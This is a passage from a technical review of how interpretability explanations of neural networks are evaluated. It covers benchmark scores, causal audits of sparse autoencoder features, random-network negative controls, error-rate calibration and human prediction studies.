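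MIB's second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a variable, such as the country a city is in. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, averaged over layers. Distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations, scored 75% for continent, 58% for country and 63% for language in Llama. A contest entry that added a simple nonlinear step scored 84%, 70% and 72%, but it did not improve results for the carried 1 in addition problems, scoring 53% against 54%. Sparse autoencoder features scored 64%, 50% and 55% on the three variables, slightly below the 68%, 53% and 58% for the ordinary dimensions of the activations.

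Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear map may itself compute the variable, as Sutter and colleagues showed. Running the same map on a network with random weights would show how much of the nine- to twelve-point gain comes from the map. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a proposal for a new competition, says that highly controlled tasks like those in InterpBench and MIB reveal only a limited amount about the most advanced models.

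### An audit of features that matched the planted ones

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) used interventions to test features that had already passed the usual comparison with planted ones. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 numbers and reconstruct them. The network represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained autoencoders on the 8 numbers and counted a planted feature as recovered if some learned direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. An autoencoder with 4 active features recovered all 22 in each of three training runs, which Bal reports as a precision of 1.00. One with 13 active features had an average precision of 0.11.

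For each planted feature, Bal presented inputs containing only that feature and ablated the best-matching learned feature. Bal then calculated specificity by dividing the fall in the target output by the average change in the other outputs. If the target falls by 0.5 and the others change by 0.003 on average, the specificity is about 167. In the steering test, Bal switched the learned feature on when the planted one was absent and measured the rise in the target output in the same way. Bal later retrained both autoencoders with every source of randomness fixed.

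| | 4 active | 13 active | 4 active, retrained | 13 active, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted features recovered | 100% | 11% | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Median ablation specificity | 168.8 | 0 | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Median steering specificity | 149.9 | 21.4 | 37.7 | 16.9 |
| Matched features never active | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |

A match that is never active when its planted feature is present has an ablation effect of exactly zero, because there is nothing to remove. In the summary, Bal overstates the result by describing the 17 of 22 (77%) as features that had passed the matching standard. A recovery rate of 11% means that only two or three of the 22 passed, and Bal names only one of the 17 as passing. The change from 11% to 18 of 22 (82%) after retraining also shows that the weaker autoencoder is unstable, and Bal audited only one training run of each autoencoder.

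The two failures in the better autoencoder are more informative, because their cosine similarities were above 0.999. The small network had stored some pairs of features as opposite directions on one line, and the autoencoder had learned one feature for each line. One learned feature was active whenever planted feature 1 appeared but never when planted feature 8 did, because an autoencoder feature can't go below zero. But pushing it in the negative direction raised the output for feature 8, with a specificity of 310. Someone could use the learned feature to steer feature 8 but not to monitor it, so a feature needs a separate test for each use.

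Bal's first steering code had a mistake that would have hidden this. It ignored the sign of the match and always pushed the learned feature towards +1. In a test case with a known answer, the main connection to the output had a weight of −0.82, and the output could not be negative. Simplified, the output was max(0, −0.82a), where a is the feature's value, so it was 0 when a = 1 and 0.82 when a = −1. The code therefore measured a steering effect of exactly 0.0 for a feature that worked. A researcher testing an ordinary network, where the answer isn't known, would probably have believed that result.

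Bal also tried the audit on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using 83 hand-written concepts and a lower matching standard of 0.5. Only 7 concepts passed, which is too few to estimate a rate, and the matching feature for one of them was never active.

### Networks with nothing to find

A negative control runs the whole method on a system that lacks what the method is meant to detect. If the method still returns an explanation, Méloux and colleagues call the result a "dead salmon". In their simplest example, they passed 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights and looked for activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some activations correlated at the usual 5% significance level because this analysis, like the one in the salmon study, did not correct for the number of tests. Such a correction doesn't remove effects that are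 larger than chance but no larger than in a random network. A classifier trained on the random model's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, presumably because the activations still carry information about the words.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied such a control to feature labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and fuzzing tests scored the labels. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores were further apart in smaller models. In a further control, the trained network received fresh random noise in place of each word, and scores fell almost to chance. The judge was therefore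 probably not relying mainly on clues in the test's layout, which should have helped it there too.

The labels for features in random networks may still be true. If a feature is active only on "How", the label "the word 'How'" describes it correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this, and they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks. Features in random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A high label score is therefore evidence about when a feature is active, but not evidence that training created the feature or that it reflects a complex computation.

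Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In three baselines, they froze its encoder at random values, froze its decoder at random values, or kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The baselines and the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.87 and 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on finding known concepts, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing facts. The two frozen baselines are cleaner controls than the third, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can still reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that start, so the third baseline can learn a good deal about a real feature.

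Different controls test different claims:

| Control | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The result does not depend on training |
| Random weights in one block | The result does not depend on what that block learned |
| A partly trained copy | The result appeared before training finished |
| Shuffled labels | The method can fit almost any labels |

Méloux and colleagues note that several controls need little computing and no retraining. Twenty random versions are enough for a test at the usual 5% level.

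Some researchers would rather build better methods than add statistical tests. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on how much a classifier can learn, are themselves statistical controls, introduced one method at a time. They tell those who would judge explanations only by their usefulness that a usefulness score without a control can also be a statistical artifact. They exempt exploratory work, which aims to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

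### Calibrating a check

Known systems and negative controls let a tester measure how often a check is wrong. The numbers here are invented.

1. Collect 100 true descriptions of components in systems with known workings.
2. Write 100 false ones with the mistakes that labellers really make, such as "animal" for a component that responds only to pets, or a circuit with its backup missing.
3. Fix the pass mark, then run the check on all 200 without telling the judge which are which.
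4. Count the errors. If 90 true descriptions and 15 false ones pass, the false-negative rate is 10% and the false-positive rate is 15%.

The share of passing descriptions that are true depends on how many of the tested descriptions are true, as well as on the false-positive rate of 15%. Suppose 30% of 1,000 new descriptions are true. Then 270 of the 300 true ones pass, along with 105 of the 700 false ones, so 72% of the 375 that pass are true, not 85%.

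| True before the check | True among those that pass | True among those that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 93% | 22% |
| 30% | 72% | 5% |
| 5% | 24% | 0.6% |

The tester usually doesn't know the first column but can estimate it from the share that pass:

share true = (share that pass − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

With 375 passes in 1,000, this gives (0.375 − 0.15)/0.75 = 0.30. If only 15% had passed, every one of them could be false.

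The result depends heavily on which false descriptions the tester uses. If the tester had borrowed labels from unrelated components, perhaps only 2 of the 100 would have passed, and a description that passed would have seemed 95% likely to be true. The result also depends on sample size. With 15 false passes in 100, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%, so the 72% estimate could be as low as 63% or as high as 81%.

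Requiring a second check with the same error rates would raise the 72% to 94% if the two checks' errors were independent. Checks that depend on the same excerpts or judge often share errors, so the tester should count how many false descriptions pass both.

These error rates apply only to the systems that produced them. A check that passes 2% of false descriptions on Tracr networks might pass 15% on InterpBench, and more on a large model with overlapping features and backup components. The tester should measure the error rate on several kinds of known system and use the worst one when interpreting a pass on the system being studied.

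## Testing whether people can follow the explanation

An explanation can pass every check described so far and still be useless to its reader. A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict what the network will do. People can also find an explanation clear and still misunderstand the component. Finding out whether people can follow an explanation therefore requires testing it on them. A language-model judge's score is no substitute, since people may apply the same description better or worse than the judge does.

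### Asking people to predict the component

Simulatability is how well someone given an explanation can predict what the component or system will do. To measure it, a tester does the following:

1. Choose new inputs, including some on which the component makes mistakes.
2. Divide people at random into three groups. One group gets the real explanation, one gets none, and one gets a deliberately wrong explanation of the same length and style.
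3. Ask everyone to predict what the component will do on the same inputs.
4. Compare the groups' accuracy.

A component's mistakes matter because people can often predict a working component by doing its job themselves. If a "find" component returns every dog in 95 of 100 pictures, anyone who can spot dogs will predict it well without an explanation.

Here are some invented results and what they would suggest:

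| No explanation | Real explanation | Wrong explanation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 45% | People used the explanation, and it helped |
| 60% | 80% | 79% | Something other than the content helped, such as closer attention |
| 60% | 61% | 60% | People ignored the explanation or couldn't apply it |
| 60% | 48% | 47% | The real explanation misled people |
| 96% | 97% | 95% | The test was too easy |

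*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a design without separate groups. The predictor P sees an input x, the model's answer y and a changed input x′, and predicts the answer to x′ twice:

- without the explanation: ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)
- with the explanation e: ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

The effect of the explanation is the gain in accuracy from ŷ₁, the prediction made before seeing it, to ŷ₂, the prediction made after. This before-and-after test needs fewer participants, but they have also had more time to think about the question by their second answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies such a test to both people and language models, and notes that a gain near zero may only mean that the first predictions were already good.

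The effect can also depend on who is predicting. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models tried to predict another model's behaviour. Explanations from a model trained to explain itself helped the weaker predictors and hurt the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Nobody has shown the same pattern in people, but testers should report results for novices and experts separately in case it exists.

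A test of a single feature can use simple questions. *C²R* (2026) had annotators read texts that activated a feature, summarise in one sentence what the feature responded to, and then mark which of 15 new texts should activate it. To test an existing label, the tester would give annotators that label instead of asking them for a summary.

People also need to understand the display before the test begins. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants first answered practice questions about an example model, which let the researchers check that participants were reading the charts correctly. They then explored a news classifier for 30 minutes. An open-ended session like this can show how people use a tool, but a prediction test is needed to check whether their conclusions are true.

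### Three early studies

Three studies from before 2024 established much of what researchers know about these tests. The studies used models that are now old, so their exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, tested a module network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. They trained one version with the correct order of modules supplied and another without it, and compared both with MAC, a network that works in steps but has no named modules. People saw which parts of the picture each network focused on at each step and rated how clear its reasoning was. In a separate test, they saw the steps without the final answer and predicted whether the network would answer correctly. Half of the 200 examples for each network were failures, so guessing would be right about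 50% of the time.

| Network | Clarity rating (out of 4) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Modules, order supplied | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 |
| Modules, order not supplied | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 |

People rated the first network clearest, but their predictions about it were not reliably better than guessing. Hu and colleagues suspect that this network had learned to imitate a sensible-looking order of modules without using that order to solve the problem. The difference in prediction accuracy between the two module networks is within the margin of error, so the study does not show that supplying the order made predictions worse. It does show that clarity ratings cannot replace a prediction test.

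Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used images as explanations in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit (a neuron or a similar component) and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. Participants were right about 80% of the time, and units in the newest models were no easier to predict than those in a model almost ten years older.

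That 80% came from the easiest possible test, in which the two new images were the unit's strongest and weakest in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the explanation used synthetic images. The units that were easier to predict in the first test were not reliably the easier ones in the harder test. People who have seen only a component's strongest examples may therefore understand little about how it usually behaves.

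In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked how many concepts people can handle. Their explanations were lists of weighted concepts, in which a bed might add 4.2 points to "bedroom" and a coffee table subtract 1.5. Each of 125 participants saw either a list of concepts or a set of example images. Participants given lists marked which concepts were in a picture, and software added up the weights to choose one of four kinds of scene.

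| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the explanation gave the model's answer when applied to the correct concepts. Someone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%, so the shortfall of about a third came from people's mistakes in applying the explanation. The lists' small advantage over example images could easily be due to chance, because scores varied widely between participants.

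The researchers recommend using no more than 32 concepts, mainly because 82% of people preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, while 6% preferred 64. Recognition was already worse at 16 concepts than at 8, and the longer lists took more time without improving predictions. For comparison, the concept bottleneck models for birds use 112 concepts.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

People do little better with written reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed sentences one at a time from two models' solutions to school maths problems and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They showed 80 people the original text and asked which of four earlier sentences had changed the later one when removed. Over 50 questions, people were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Technical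 education, experience with AI and extra time made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

People's accuracy differed greatly between the models. They were right 37.8% of the time about DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% of the time about Qwen3-32B. The Qwen result is below chance, which suggests that Qwen's text led readers to the wrong sentences.

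One of the study's examples shows why the task is hard. In the problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," but a reader would naturally choose the one that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began by considering what to find first. Deleting the restatement had no effect, possibly because the question still contained "60". The test also counts a change in what the model writes next as dependence, even if the solution would end up the same. The results are therefore strong evidence that readers cannot predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solves the problem.

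Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested people on features from sparse autoencoders for images. Sixteen people described two features in their own words, then predicted how active each feature would be on new pictures. A language model did the same from written captions. The predictions were scored by their correlation with the features' real activity.

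| Feature | People, average | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Most people named "branches" and "water" correctly but found it harder to predict the features' activity. A name like "water" doesn't specify how much water a picture needs or whether a puddle counts. The feature was completely inactive on six pictures, and only seven of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of these as inactive. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

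The study covered only two features and 16 people, too few to show how well people understand such features in general. Chiaburu and colleagues also ran their shuffled-caption control only on the language model. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a model's score as a measure of what people can do with the same kind of description.

### ELIA and its two links

Most people cannot read an attribution graph, so some researchers have language models describe the analysis in ordinary sentences. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that does this for OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. ELIA shows which input words influenced the output, which known tasks the model's internal representation of the prompt resembles, and which features form a circuit. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL, then writes an explanation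 of each chart.

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science students, who answered three multiple-choice questions about each of three pages. Novices got 95% right, students with some experience 98%, and experts 100%. Experience did not correlate significantly with score, and Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA reduced the barriers for beginners.

The study cannot support that conclusion by itself. No group used the charts without the written explanations, or with wrong ones, so we can't rule out that the questions were easy. Nearly everyone got nearly everything right, which left little room for experience to make a difference. Students also often relied on the person running the session for context, and the main circuit graph overwhelmed many of them. They preferred an interactive view that isolated the connections of one chosen feature.

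ELIA also checks its explanations automatically. Qwen lists the factual claims in its own text, and software compares the numbers and names in them with the stored analysis. For broader claims, Qwen itself judges whether they fit the data, using fixed rules meant to stop it from approving its own text by default. In the part of ELIA that describes individual features, 120 of 125 claims (96%) passed.

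A reader can learn about OLMo-2 from the text only if the analysis matches the model and the text matches the analysis. The 96% measures only the match between the text and the analysis. For example, the check approved a claim that a feature in layer 10 responds to "country-related terms" because the stored label was "Identifying country-related terms". Qwen had written that label from the words that activated the feature most strongly. If the label is wrong, a sentence that repeats it still passes the check.

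Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the labels are true of the model. If errors in the two links are independent, about 67% of the claims (0.96 × 0.70) accurately report a true label.

The check can be too lenient even about the text. In one description of a whole circuit, a claim about what the early layers do passed because it fitted a "well-established general principle". Such a claim would pass regardless of what OLMo-2 did with that prompt.

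Eidt and Feldhus tested part of the link between model and analysis. Removing the features and paths that ELIA had selected changed the output's probability much more than removing random ones. This is good evidence that the selected features matter, but it doesn't show that their labels are right, which would require testing the labels on new inputs.

### What a short account leaves out

Shortening a description usually makes it less accurate. Oikarinen and colleagues compared long and short versions of descriptions such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat" for neurons in an image model. With one method, descriptions that averaged 4.4 concepts had a correlation of 0.29 with the neurons' activity, compared with 0.18 for descriptions limited to one concept. An image-matching model calculated these scores, so they don't show how much accuracy a person would lose by using the shorter descriptions.

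A reader may still do better with the shorter version, because longer ones are harder to apply. Suppose a full account of a component has five rules. In these invented figures, a reader predicts correctly only when a rule covers the input and the reader applies it properly:

| Rules shown | Inputs covered | Applied correctly | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
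| 3 | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| 5 | 98% | 65% | 64% |

Two or three rules work best here, although the five-rule explanation is the most faithful. The best length will differ between components and readers, so the tester should try several lengths on people. Ramaswamy and colleagues involved readers in this choice by showing them a bar chart of how often explanations of each length matched the model.

An explanation of any length should show the reader what it leaves out. An account of "find" might read: "In 95 of 100 street photographs, find returned every dog. In the other five, it missed dogs that were small or partly hidden. Nobody has tested it on drawings." Examples of failures should appear beside the successes, with a link to the full account. A circuit diagram should show the share of influence that comes from error terms as a separate block, because without it the named features seem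 to account for everything. The writer can also label each sentence with its support, such as "matches the analysis", "tested by intervention" or "untested".

The tester can check whether readers notice these warnings by allowing "can't tell" as an answer. Suppose two versions of an account both lead to 80 correct predictions out of 100. Readers of the version without warnings get the other 20 wrong, while readers of the version with warnings answer "can't tell" on 15 and get five wrong. Both versions have the same accuracy, so the tester should also report how many predictions were wrong.
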